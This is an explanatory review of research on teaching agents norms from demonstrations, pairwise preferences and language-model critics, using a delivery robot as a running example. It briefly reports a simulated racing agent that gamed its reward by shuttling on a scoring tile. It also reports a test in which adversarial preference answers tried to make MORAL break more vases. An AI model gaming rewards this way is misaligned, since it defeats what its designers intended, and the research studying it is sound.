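Where the agent and the demonstrators behave alike, the two terms cancel and the scores don't change. Retraining a policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues adjust ζ several times using the same recordings. They reweight the recordings to account for these changes, and collect new recordings once the old and new policies would differ too much.

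In the delivery example, the first policy crosses the flower bed about 95% of the time and the five walkers never do, so the bed's score falls. The next policy takes the paving 88% of the time and the gravel 12%. Since none of the five walkers used the gravel, the update pushes its score down slightly too. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that pulls every score towards 1. This term serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold and also needs tuning.

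Anwar and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In one, an agent was supposed to drive laps of a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto certain tiles. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile and scored more than a demonstrator who drove the laps properly. The other two simulations used standard simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which earned reward for covering distance. Walking backwards was easier for these robots than walking forwards, so they were forbidden from going more than 3 units behind the origin. In all three simulations, the trained agents did about as well as the demonstrators.

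A simpler method, which trained a classifier once to tell demonstrations from the behaviour of an unconstrained agent, did much worse. Another, adapted from imitation learning, did equally well until Anwar and colleagues reused its constraint for robots with different bodies or rewards. Those robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, evidently because the constraint forbade too much. Counting violations alone can't detect this failure, known as over-constraining, because a robot that never moves also commits none.

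### People who bend the rule

All of this assumes that no demonstrator ever breaks the rule. Of the 100 walks described earlier, 24 crossed the flower bed. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single crossing would rule out a ban on the bed, so the learner would conclude that nobody minds people crossing it.

Soft constraints can represent a rule that people usually follow. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) uses a grid where actions, states and features carry different penalties instead of being banned outright. But the same walks can produce different robot behaviour, depending on how the designer interprets them. The walkers stepped on 0.48 flower-bed cells per trip on average. If the designer treats 0.48 as a limit on that average, the robot will cross the bed on 24% of its trips, reproducing the walkers' lapses. If the designer instead uses the penalty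 of 2 per cell fitted earlier, a robot that maximises its total reward will never cross, because the short route is then worth 2 and the paved route 3. The penalty seems the better choice if the crossings were mistakes. If they were legitimate exceptions, such as letting a wheelchair pass, neither approach works, because the robot needs to know when the exception applies.

Demonstrators can also fall short at the task itself. The maximum-entropy model allows for this with a parameter β, which multiplies the return. A high β describes people who nearly always take the best permitted route, and a β of zero describes people who choose at random. The calculations above set β to 1. For the five paved walks, other values give:

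| β | Gain from forbidding the flower bed | Expected gravel walkers once the bed is forbidden | Gain from forbidding the gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 27% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 12% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5.98 | 1.8% | 0.02 |

The evidence for forbidding the flower bed is strong however careless the learner assumes people are, but the evidence for forbidding the gravel depends on that assumption. If the learner expects many people to wander onto the gravel, their absence suggests that the gravel is forbidden. A learner that overestimates people's carelessness will therefore forbid too much.

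Scobee and Sastry's formula, like the maximum-entropy model it is based on, is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Of the 18 main methods that Liu and colleagues list, 13 can handle uncertain outcomes.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a network much like Anwar and colleagues' but lets the user choose a confidence level for the learned constraint. According to Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, the method looks for a constraint that is, with high probability, at least as strict as the true one. This protects against missed violations but not against forbidding too much, since a constraint that forbids everything would satisfy any confidence level.

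### Human drivers in a simulator

In one of the more demanding recent comparisons, Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated vehicles by keyboard and gave each learning method 40 of these recordings for each of four tasks. The methods received the task reward but not the simulator's safety cost, which rises with every violation. Each result is an average over three training runs, with 40 test episodes per run.

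Their own method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how closely a state resembles those the human drivers visited, without trying to identify the constraint. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, a penalty that grows as the resemblance falls. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar step in the recordings, so that a large possible reward doesn't lead it there.

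SafeQIL judges each step individually because multiplying scores along a trajectory can be harsh. If the network gives every step a score of 0.99, a trajectory of 100 steps scores only 0.37, and a single low-scoring step can ruin the score of the whole trajectory. When steps are judged individually, an agent that strays into unfamiliar states can still gain by returning to familiar ones.

The table lists reward first and safety cost second. VICRL is a variant of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

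| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.47 / 49.15 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 11.39 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.81 / 392.20 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 24.28 / 0 |
| Drive to buttons | 19.49 / 299.27 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −3.81 / 70.11 | 14.11 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.50 / 245.36 | −9.05 / 55.80 | −0.62 / 57.20 | 7.46 / 0 |

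VICRL did very well on the circling task, where the only constraint is a boundary. On the task with scattered hazards, it had a higher safety cost than the unconstrained agent, and on the last two tasks it avoided most violations by failing to do what the task required. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute those failures to over-constraining. They also ran Anwar and colleagues' method with two groups of settings, and it left a safety cost of roughly 180 to 200 on the pushing task.

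SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on every task, by between 30% and 92%, but its final reward was negative on the last two. On the button task, its safety cost varied so much between runs that the standard deviation, 72.96, was larger than the average. The human drivers completed all four tasks without a violation, so the constraints didn't make the tasks impossible. On this evidence, 40 good demonstrations and a known task reward are not yet enough for an agent to be both safe and competent when there are many hazards.

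### Learning without breaking the rule first

Anwar and colleagues' agent learns what is forbidden by doing it. Its first policy crosses the flower bed, and the network lowers the bed's score only afterwards. This does no damage in a simulator, but a robot on a real street shouldn't have to damage the flowers to learn that people avoid them. Some methods learn only from existing recordings, but these typically include behaviour that may break the rule.

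Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned model to generate the bad examples instead. The learner first trains the model on the demonstrations to predict how actions change the state. It then takes short stretches of the demonstrations, alters the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened. If an altered version would have earned more than the original, counting the estimated value of its final state, the learner treats it as a probable violation. Training also applies a condition from optimisation theory to the demonstrations themselves, which implies that a constraint was present wherever the demonstrator stopped short of available reward.

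The first part extends an idea of Chou, Berenson and Ozay, who had treated trajectories that score better than the demonstration as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative with a higher reward must break the constraint somewhere, provided that the demonstrator behaved optimally and the predictions are exact. People rarely behave optimally. If an absent-minded walker took the gravel when the paving was open, the paving would have the higher reward and the learner would count walking on it as a violation. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the conditions to hold exactly and use the test only as a rough filter.

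Their experiments used simulated demonstrators. In four mazes with hidden obstacles, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as the shared area divided by the total area the two covered. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best rival, which also had recordings of unsafe behaviour. However, they marked the worst-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so the comparison tests whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place but gives little evidence about whether it would forbid too much.

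Zhang and colleagues also tested five simulated robots whose forbidden regions were unknown to the learner. On one four-legged robot, the number of violating steps per 1,000 fell from 82.3 with the same rival method to 15.3 with theirs, and the task return rose slightly. Average violations fell by 35% to 97% across the five robots, although the task return was lower on three. In a simpler test, they told the learner that the constraint was a limit on position and gave it one demonstration. The true limit was −3. The learner estimated it as −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for a four-legged robot, where it wrongly forbade almost a third of the permitted space behind the origin. The main method also requires a known task reward that varies smoothly, which rules out rewards such as a single bonus for arriving.

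Yang and Sibai use an inferred constraint to correct an existing controller's commands. Their safety filter uses a control barrier function, *B*, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps *B* from falling too fast as it approaches zero. If *B* is correct, a vehicle that starts in the safe region stays there.

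To learn *B*, Yang and Sibai alternate between simulating the filtered controller and training a constraint function to tell the states it visits from those the demonstrators visit. The constraint function then labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and *B* learns from the labels. This requires a known model of the vehicle's motion and demonstrations that cover most of the safe region. In four simulations, including a car, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, they measured safety, task success and how much the filter changed the commands. The learned filter outperformed two earlier ways of learning such filters from demonstrations and came close to one trained on true safety labels. The demonstrators were programs using correct barrier functions, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human habits.

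### Unrewarding or forbidden?

When a learner sees that people don't go somewhere, it has to decide whether the place is forbidden or they have no reason to go there. It can infer their reasons only from the task reward. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the evidence for a ban is −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of people who would go there if it were allowed. When *q* is close to zero, so is the evidence, whether or not the place is forbidden.

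Suppose a 12-step route to the door, with a task return of −2, crosses a private vegetable patch. Even with the flower bed off limits, the model predicts that only 0.6% of walkers would go that way. Forbidding the patch would gain only 0.006, far below any sensible threshold, so the learner does not forbid it. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm made the same error when it missed the diagonal move. The error does no harm while the robot delivers to this door, since the robot has no more reason than anyone else to walk 12 steps, but it becomes a problem when the patch is a shortcut to the next address.

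The learner can also make the opposite error, inferring a ban that doesn't exist, if it expects too many people to take a route. Suppose walkers dislike getting gravel in their shoes, and avoiding it is worth 2 points to them that the task reward leaves out. With the bed off limits, about 1.8% of them will take the gravel, rather than the 12% the learner expects. Even among 100 walkers, there is a 16% chance that none will use the gravel, and the learner will then mistake their dislike for a rule against it. The false ban does the robot no harm until roadworks close the paving and leave it with no permitted route.

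*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) clearly demonstrates this second error. Its method, MOCI, does not assume that everyone has the same known goal. It sorts unlabelled trajectories into a fixed number of groups, fits a reward to each group, and adds a shared constraint only if doing so raises the joint probability of all the trajectories. In a 6-by-6 grid where water was forbidden, ten synthetic trajectories came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless squares that neither agent had any reason to visit.

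On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's constraints had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. Having two groups doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because the error was still only about 0.027 when Shah, Lisowska and colleagues made MOCI treat everyone as a single group, and 0.023 when it used two. Fitting the reward along with the constraint may matter more, since the other methods assume the reward is already known. Even with two groups, about 13% of the states that MOCI marked as forbidden were harmless. The user also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and MOCI can't represent rules that people occasionally break.

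The standard tests make the problem look easier than it is. Anwar and colleagues chose to forbid the area behind their robots because the robots found it easier to walk backwards. An unconstrained agent maximising the reward therefore went into the forbidden area, so *q* was large and the demonstrators' absence from that area was informative. Many social norms, however, forbid things that people have little reason to do anyway. Few people have anything to gain by opening a neighbour's letters, for example, so recordings of ordinary errands contain almost no evidence that doing so is wrong.

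Recording varied errands helps, but nobody can record one for every forbidden place. It may be quicker to show someone a trajectory in which the robot crosses the gravel and ask whether they mind.

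## Learning from people who disagree, and asking them for corrections

Asking people to compare trajectories can help establish what the norm is, for example whether anyone minds a robot on the gravel. It can also help establish how much weight a known norm should have against the task or another norm. Demonstrations are poor evidence of that weight when the demonstrators disagree. If one resident always hurries and another always spares the flowers, recordings of both show each resident's priorities, but not whose priorities a robot serving the whole street should follow.

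In 2022, Peschl and colleagues introduced MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), which learns a separate norm reward from each demonstrator and adds the task reward as a further component. While the agent trains, a person corrects it by comparing pairs of its trajectories. These comparisons set the trade-off weights that a designer would otherwise choose by hand.

### One reward for each demonstrator

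The first stage uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. It approximates the maximum-entropy method with neural networks, so it can handle worlds with too many trajectories to list. Two programs train against each other. A policy learns to imitate the demonstrator, while a classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. For action *a* in state *s*, the discriminator estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as

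D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and *f* is the neural network inside the discriminator. The policy earns log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Suppose *f* is −2.3 for stepping onto the flower bed, so exp(f) is 0.1, and the policy takes that step half the time. D is then 0.17, and the policy gets a reward of −1.6 for the step, so it learns to take it less often. Once it takes the step only 10% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. The discriminator now does no better than chance, and MORAL keeps *f* as this demonstrator's norm reward.

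The network has the form f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where *h* acts like the potential in reward shaping. Fu and colleagues intended designers to keep only *g*, but Peschl and colleagues use all of *f*, which spreads the reward over many steps. Peschl (2021) argues in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the thesis in which he developed MORAL, that this makes trade-offs easier. If the norm reward came only after the agent had helped everyone, the agent would get no norm reward for helping a few people and then getting on with its job.

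Learned rewards have no natural scale, so MORAL divides each one by the absolute value of the average return that the imitating policy gets on it. A policy that faithfully imitates either demonstrator then gets an average return of about 1 in absolute value on that demonstrator's reward.

### Which of these two is better?

The agent now has a vector of rewards, **r**, with one component for the task and one for each demonstrator. A vector of weights, **w**, combines these into a single number. MORAL keeps a probability distribution over possible values of **w**. This distribution starts out uniform over all vectors of non-negative weights with length at most 1.

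To learn from a comparison, MORAL needs a model of how people answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. The probability that a person with weights **w** prefers trajectory *i* to trajectory *j* is

P(i preferred to j | **w**) = exp(**w**·**r**(i)) / (exp(**w**·**r**(i)) + exp(**w**·**r**(j)))

where **r**(i) is the vector of returns for *i*. This is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from.

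For the delivery robot, suppose that only two weightings of task and norm are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and that both are equally likely. Applying them to the routes' returns of (6, −4), (3, 0) and (1, 0) gives:

| Weights (task, norm) | Short | Paved | Gravel | Chance of preferring paved to short | Chance of preferring paved to gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
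| (0.3, 0.7) | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

A person compares the short and paved routes and prefers the paved one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second weighting rises from 0.50 to

0.5 × 0.87 / (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.17) ≈ 0.84

MORAL then trains the agent on the average of the weightings, counting each in proportion to its probability. Before the answer, the average was (0.55, 0.45), which made the short route worth 1.5 and the paved route 1.65, almost a tie. After the answer, the average is about (0.38, 0.62), which makes the short route worth −0.2 and the paved route 1.1.

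The same calculation shows why normalization is needed. If every return were ten times as large, this one answer would cut the probability of the first weighting to about 1 in 9 million. A person who clicked the wrong route would then need many more answers to undo the mistake.

### Choosing the question

Some comparisons are a waste of the person's time. Both weightings favour the paved route over the gravel, so learning that someone agrees would only lower the second weighting's probability from 0.50 to 0.44. MORAL scores each possible question by how much probability the answer would remove, assuming that the person gives whichever answer removes less:

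score = min( E[1 − P(i preferred to j)], E[1 − P(j preferred to i)] )

Here E is the average over the current distribution of weights. For the short and paved routes, the two terms are 0.48 and 0.52, so the score is 0.48. For the paved and gravel routes, they are 0.26 and 0.74, so the score is only 0.26.

Taken literally, this rule gives two identical trajectories the highest possible score, 0.50, because the model gives either answer a 50% chance under every weighting, even though the answer would be useless. In practice, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(**w**·Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two vectors of returns, to make the distribution easier to sample. In the example, the second weighting still rises to 0.83. If the query score also uses this replacement, the flaw disappears. A pair of identical trajectories then scores 0, as does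 the paved and gravel pair, while the short and paved pair scores 0.40.

Searching every possible pair of trajectories would take too long. Instead, MORAL repeats a shorter procedure:

1. Train the agent for a fixed period on the current average weights.
2. During that period, sample pairs of the agent's own trajectories and save the pair with the highest score.
3. Ask the person about that pair, update the distribution over weights and start again.

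### A weighted compromise

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about what the weighted sum of rewards amounts to. It assumes that the weights are fixed, non-negative and add up to 1, that every reward comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and that training also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. The resulting policy is then

π* = argmin over π of Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ pᵢ)

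where pᵢ is the distribution of trajectories that the model attributes to demonstrator *i*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, the agent behaves so that its weighted average divergence from the demonstrators is as small as possible.

The proof starts with the divergence from π to pᵢ, which equals the expected sum of log π − fᵢ along a trajectory, plus a constant. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the weighted average of these divergences is the expected sum of log π − Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ, plus another constant. Minimising this average is therefore the same as maximising the weighted reward plus the bonus for randomness.

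In the thesis, Peschl adds that the best compromise is a weighted geometric mean, in which each trajectory's probability is proportional to the product of the pᵢ, each raised to the power wᵢ. The agent can match it exactly if actions have certain outcomes. Suppose two residents with equal weight choose routes as follows:

| Route | First resident | Second resident | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
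|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 11% |
| Paved | 39% | 79% | 59% | 82% |
| Gravel | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 7% |

The geometric mean favours what both residents find acceptable. The second resident's near-refusal to cross the flowers lowers the short route from 30.5% to 11%, which seems a sensible way to treat objections. But the geometric mean equally protects a resident who avoids the gravel only out of habit.

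Peschl also proves that if all the demonstrators are sufficiently unlikely to do something, the compromise is unlikely to do it too, whatever the weights. How unlikely they must be depends on how much they have in common. Suppose two people each break a vase on 0.1% of walks. On their other walks, one nearly always turns left and the other nearly always turns right, with each taking the other's usual turn on 0.1% of all walks. An equal compromise breaks a vase on about 1.6% of walks, sixteen times as often as either person. The compromise heavily penalizes each person's usual turn because the other person avoids it, so vase-breaking walks make up a larger share of what remains.

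This protection covers only rewards learned from demonstrators. The designers write the task reward themselves, and when MORAL adds it, the theorem describes an agent that maximises task return while being pulled towards the demonstrators' compromise. If the pull is weak, the agent may do things that every demonstrator avoids.

### Rescuing people from a fire

No human took part in either of MORAL's test worlds, where trained programs gave the demonstrations and simple rules answered the agent's questions. The first world, Emergency, is a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps, and its task reward is 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. It learned the norm of rescuing people from demonstrations by a program trained only to rescue them. When asked to compare trajectories, the simulated person chose the one that rescued more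 people or, in a tie, the one with more firefighting.

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues that learns a single reward from comparisons, without demonstrations or a given task reward.

| | MORAL | Preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 1,000 |
| People saved (of 6) | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 5.62 ± 0.17 |
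| Steps of firefighting | 40.1 ± 2.9 | 12.3 ± 3.0 |

These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations. The difference in people saved is too small to matter, but MORAL's agent spent more than three times as long fighting the fire. It also came close to the best trade-off the researchers found by trying many weights by hand. Ten questions were enough for it to save everyone consistently, though it fought the fire less. With five, it mostly just rescued people.

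The comparison is unfair to the other method because MORAL already had a reward for firefighting and a learned reward for rescue, so people's answers only had to set their relative weight. The other method had to learn from people's answers that either activity mattered at all. Peschl advises interpreting the result with care. I think it shows that people shouldn't be asked for information that a task reward or a recording could supply.

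In further tests, average performance hardly changed even when 30% of the simulated person's answers were random, although it varied more from run to run. About 15% of the answers were then wrong, since a random answer is right half the time. Asking about random pairs also worked about as well as choosing which pairs to ask about. When Peschl multiplied the task reward by ten, MORAL did better with chosen pairs, but its results differed a great deal between runs.

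### Deliveries, chores and vases

The second world, Delivery, is a harder test because its demonstrators disagree. Its 16-by-16 grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, and the agent has only 50 steps. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for each delivery. One simulated demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided the vases, which break when stepped on.

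The simulated person wanted deliveries, help and cleaning in a certain ratio, and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to it. Peschl and colleagues trained agents for every ratio that can be formed from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with 25 questions each. Most agents came close to the requested ratio. For example, when the person wanted two deliveries and three cleaned tiles for every person helped, the agent on average made about five deliveries, cleaned seven tiles and helped three people.

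Agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because the task reward ignores vases. Only the two learned rewards discouraged breaking them, and a high task weight reduced the influence of those rewards. Some agents still delivered a reasonable number of packages and broke few vases, but nobody had asked the simulated person about vases, so the outcome depended on priorities about other things. Someone who tells a robot to deliver faster may not realise that this also makes it more likely to break things.

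To test whether a malicious person could corrupt the agent, Peschl and colleagues removed the task reward and always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases, and their weights couldn't be negative, so no preferences could reverse that. This protection requires every reward in the mixture to discourage the harmful behaviour on its own. The task reward doesn't do so, which means the result may not hold for an agent that also receives it.

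Choosing the questions helped more here than in Emergency. With more than ten questions, the deviation from the requested ratio was less than half as large with chosen pairs as with random pairs. With very few questions, chosen pairs did slightly worse, possibly because the first informative answers shift the average weights to one side before later answers shift them back. Making 10% of the answers random increased the deviation sharply, and further noise increased it less. Even with 30% random answers, 50 chosen questions did slightly better than 50 random ones answered without noise.

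People's mistakes are unlikely to be this random. Someone watching a robot may notice a parcel arriving but overlook a cracked vase every time, and asking more questions wouldn't correct that bias. Peschl expects that synthetic answers made MORAL look better than human answers would have, and cites research in which synthetic demonstrations affected how well adversarial inverse reinforcement learning performed.

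The preference-only method also did worse in Delivery, even with 5,000 questions. The simulated person answering them preferred trajectories that resembled MORAL's average results, so the method could at best match those results. It approximated the requested ratios but, for two of the three tested, didn't learn to avoid vases, probably because too few trajectories in the compared pairs avoided them.

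### What comparisons can't settle

MORAL resists malicious answers because answers can change only the weights of existing rewards, but for the same reason they can't introduce a norm that no demonstrator showed. If none of the rewards concerns gravel, asking whether people mind the robot on the gravel will only change the weights of unrelated rewards, and the robot won't learn whether they mind. The preference-only method could in principle learn this, but it would need many more comparisons.

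A weighted sum also can't express every reasonable priority. Suppose a fourth route takes 6 steps and crosses one flower-bed cell, for a return of (4, −2). It is Pareto-optimal, because it is faster than the paved route and does less damage than the short one. But it beats the short route only if the norm weight is at least as large as the task weight, and it beats the paved route only if the task weight is at least twice the norm weight. No positive weights meet both conditions, so MORAL will never rank this route first, however many questions it asks a resident who thinks one trampled cell is the right compromise.

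Peschl justifies weighted sums with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem implies that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, provided the Pareto front has no dents like the one in this example. The argument also requires the demonstrators to have the same beliefs about how the world works. Two residents who agree about what matters may still disagree about where the robot should go if one thinks a trampled flower recovers overnight and the other thinks it dies. A fixed set of weights can't resolve that kind of disagreement.

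MORAL needs to know who produced each recording, and it trains a separate reward for each demonstrator. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible with large collections of recordings from real people. Any errors in the learned rewards also carry over, and performance dropped when the researchers trained new policies on those rewards.

The agent's questions come only from its recent behaviour, so once it stops crossing the flower bed, it can't ask whether crossing would sometimes be acceptable. Peschl and colleagues kept the agent's behaviour varied by rewarding randomness, which was enough in their crowded grids. For worlds where informative events are rare, they suggest using a separate policy to find useful questions.

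MORAL learns from several demonstrators, but one person settles the trade-off between them. Taking answers from everyone wouldn't solve this, because MORAL would treat the answers as coming from one inconsistent person. In the earlier example, suppose one resident prefers the paved route to the short one and a second resident prefers the reverse. The two answers nearly cancel, and the probability of the second weighting ends at 0.45. The average weights then value both routes at about 1.7, so the robot has little reason to choose one over the other, although both residents have a clear preference. A group could vote on the final trade-off instead, but MORAL has no procedure for this.

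### Groups with different priorities

More recently, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, group people with similar priorities instead of seeking one set of weights for everyone. They assume that people roughly agree on what a value such as comfort means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their method learns one shared scoring function per value and one set of weights per group. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, refits the scoring functions and weights, and repeats. Occasional random changes to the groups keep it from getting stuck on a poor solution.

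They tested it on real choices. In a Swiss survey, 388 people had each made nine choices between two train journeys that differed in time, cost, number of changes and how often the trains ran. With a single set of weights, the model matched 80.7% of the average person's choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%:

| Group | People | Main priority | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
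| 1 | 262 | Comfort | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 88 | Time | 23% | 3% |
| 3 | 38 | Cost | 3% | 16% |

Business travellers were concentrated in the group that valued time, which is encouraging because the method had no information about the purpose of the trips. The improvement in fit is small, though, and the number of groups was partly a judgement call. The researchers chose three groups because two hardly improved the fit, even though two scored best on their index.

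The participants also never said what they valued. The researchers chose the three values and defined each by features of a journey. When one journey had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, they left the model to determine which was more comfortable. The model could therefore attribute choices made for other reasons to comfort, which may help explain why comfort dominates the largest group. The study contains no reinforcement learning agent, and choosing a train once is much simpler than judging a robot's whole route.

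*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that act over many steps. Each person says which of two trajectories better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns a reward for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a policy that can follow any of those sets. Unlike MORAL, it doesn't need demonstrations sorted by person or a single judge of the final trade-off.

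This study used 15 simulated people in a firefighting world and 28 in a driving world. On comparisons withheld from training, the learned groups matched 96.8% of individuals' overall preferences in the firefighting world and 90.8% in the driving world. A related algorithm that learns from comparisons without forming groups matched 92.2% and 89.0%. The new method's advantage was larger in learning what some of the values meant. In the driving world, for example, its safety judgments matched those of the simulated people in 88% of comparisons, against 75% for the other algorithm.

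An earlier version of the method, which learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, shows why it helps to keep asking people for comparisons during training. In the firefighting world, its reward matched 91.5% of overall preferences, but policies trained on it were incompetent. The fixed comparisons evidently left out distinctions that mattered once an agent began to pursue the reward. When people also compared the agent's current trajectories, the resulting policies reached about 95% of the hypervolume (a measure of the quality and range of the trade-offs covered) achieved by training on the true rewards.

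The new method still relies on linear weights, its results varied between runs, and it requires more questions than would be practical to ask real people. In the firefighting world, fewer than half of the groups' policies lay exactly on the best trade-off curve, though most were close.

Giving each group its own policy makes sense for a travel planner, which serves one person at a time. But a delivery robot shares the street with all the groups, so it must choose one route even if people in a hurry want it to cross the flower bed and everyone else wants it to go round. Knowing the groups would at least show which ones a chosen route disadvantages, which a single average would hide.

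### Changing the trade-off after training

People's priorities can also change after training. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) proposed training a set of policies with different trade-offs in advance and switching between them during use. The agent starts with a default policy, observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sound, and estimates which objective went wrong. It then selects another policy, which might be a neighbouring one on the Pareto front so that its behaviour changes gradually. It could also store a separate setting for each user.

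For each objective, one version of the update subtracts the return the user would consider ideal from the return they observed, then multiplies the difference by the user's reaction. The objective's importance changes in proportion to the product. Suppose displeasure is −1, the ideal norm return is 0, and the robot has just crossed the flowers, earning a norm return of −4. The product is +4, so the norm becomes more important. Scaling factors and thresholds determine how strongly the agent responds.

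The calculation is simple, but the agent has to know the user's ideal returns and what the user was reacting to. A resident who frowns as the robot arrives may be upset about the flowers, annoyed by a late parcel or thinking about something else. A pairwise comparison takes the user more effort, but the agent knows which two outcomes the answer is about. Harland and colleagues describe the framework without testing it, so it is not known how well an agent could interpret such reactions.

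They also acknowledge that the agent adjusts only after it has done something the user dislikes, and that a better policy next time may not make up for the harm. They therefore suggest combining the method with predictions of what users want, explanations of each change, and ways to repair the damage.

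## Using a language model to judge the agent's actions

A norm critic is a language model or text classifier that scores an agent's actions for acceptability. People can answer only so many questions, and a robot on a real street will meet many situations that nobody demonstrated or asked about, such as the chance to open a neighbour's letters. But people have written plenty about why opening someone else's letters is wrong, and a norm critic draws on such writing.

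Designers usually build one into training as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's situation and a possible action in words, such as "I drive across the flower bed".
2. The critic returns a judgement, which may be a probability that the action is wrong, a score on a scale or a choice between two options.
3. A formula turns the judgement into a norm reward or a penalty, often by means of a threshold.
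4. The designers compare a sample of judgements with people's and adjust the threshold or the critic.
5. They store the judgements for reuse, or train a smaller model to reproduce them, because training an agent takes a huge number of judgements.

### A children's comic as a source of norms

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus never does, so their actions are already labeled as good or bad. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on text from the strip, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other text collections.

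The agents acted in three small text-based worlds. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates along the way. In Superhero World, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers, while a longer way avoids violence. In Clerk World, a post office worker stamps forms for points and misses out on some points for each customer they help.

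Fifty crowd workers described the possible actions in their own words, and the classifier judged these descriptions. The researchers labelled which actions were normative and counted how often each trained agent chose them, rather than asking people to rate the agents.

The classifier gives one score for "acceptable" and another for "unacceptable", and three agents used these scores in different ways. One agent's task reward was multiplied by the "acceptable" score, and another's by the difference between the two scores. The third agent's task reward was unchanged, but the difference was used to adjust its preferences among actions before it chose one.

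In Superhero World, the two agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route, while the third favoured it less consistently. In Clerk World, the first two hardly helped anyone, probably because helping a customer earns no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. The third agent helped much more often, but its task score was only about 40% of the highest observed.

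The classifier was much less reliable on these actions than on the comic. Its average scores include some strange ones:

| Action | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these figures, walking south is worse than shooting someone. Small changes in wording also affected the agents' behavior. The researchers trained agents in Superhero World on three sets of paraphrases of the same actions. With two sets, the agents strongly preferred the peaceful actions, but with the third, they mixed peaceful and violent ones because the classifier had misclassified some descriptions.

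### Lowering the value of bad actions

Later that year, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much larger test. The team spent six months labelling every morally relevant event in the source code of 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, more than 400,000 lines in all, and rated each event's severity from 1 to 3. By these labels, 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral.

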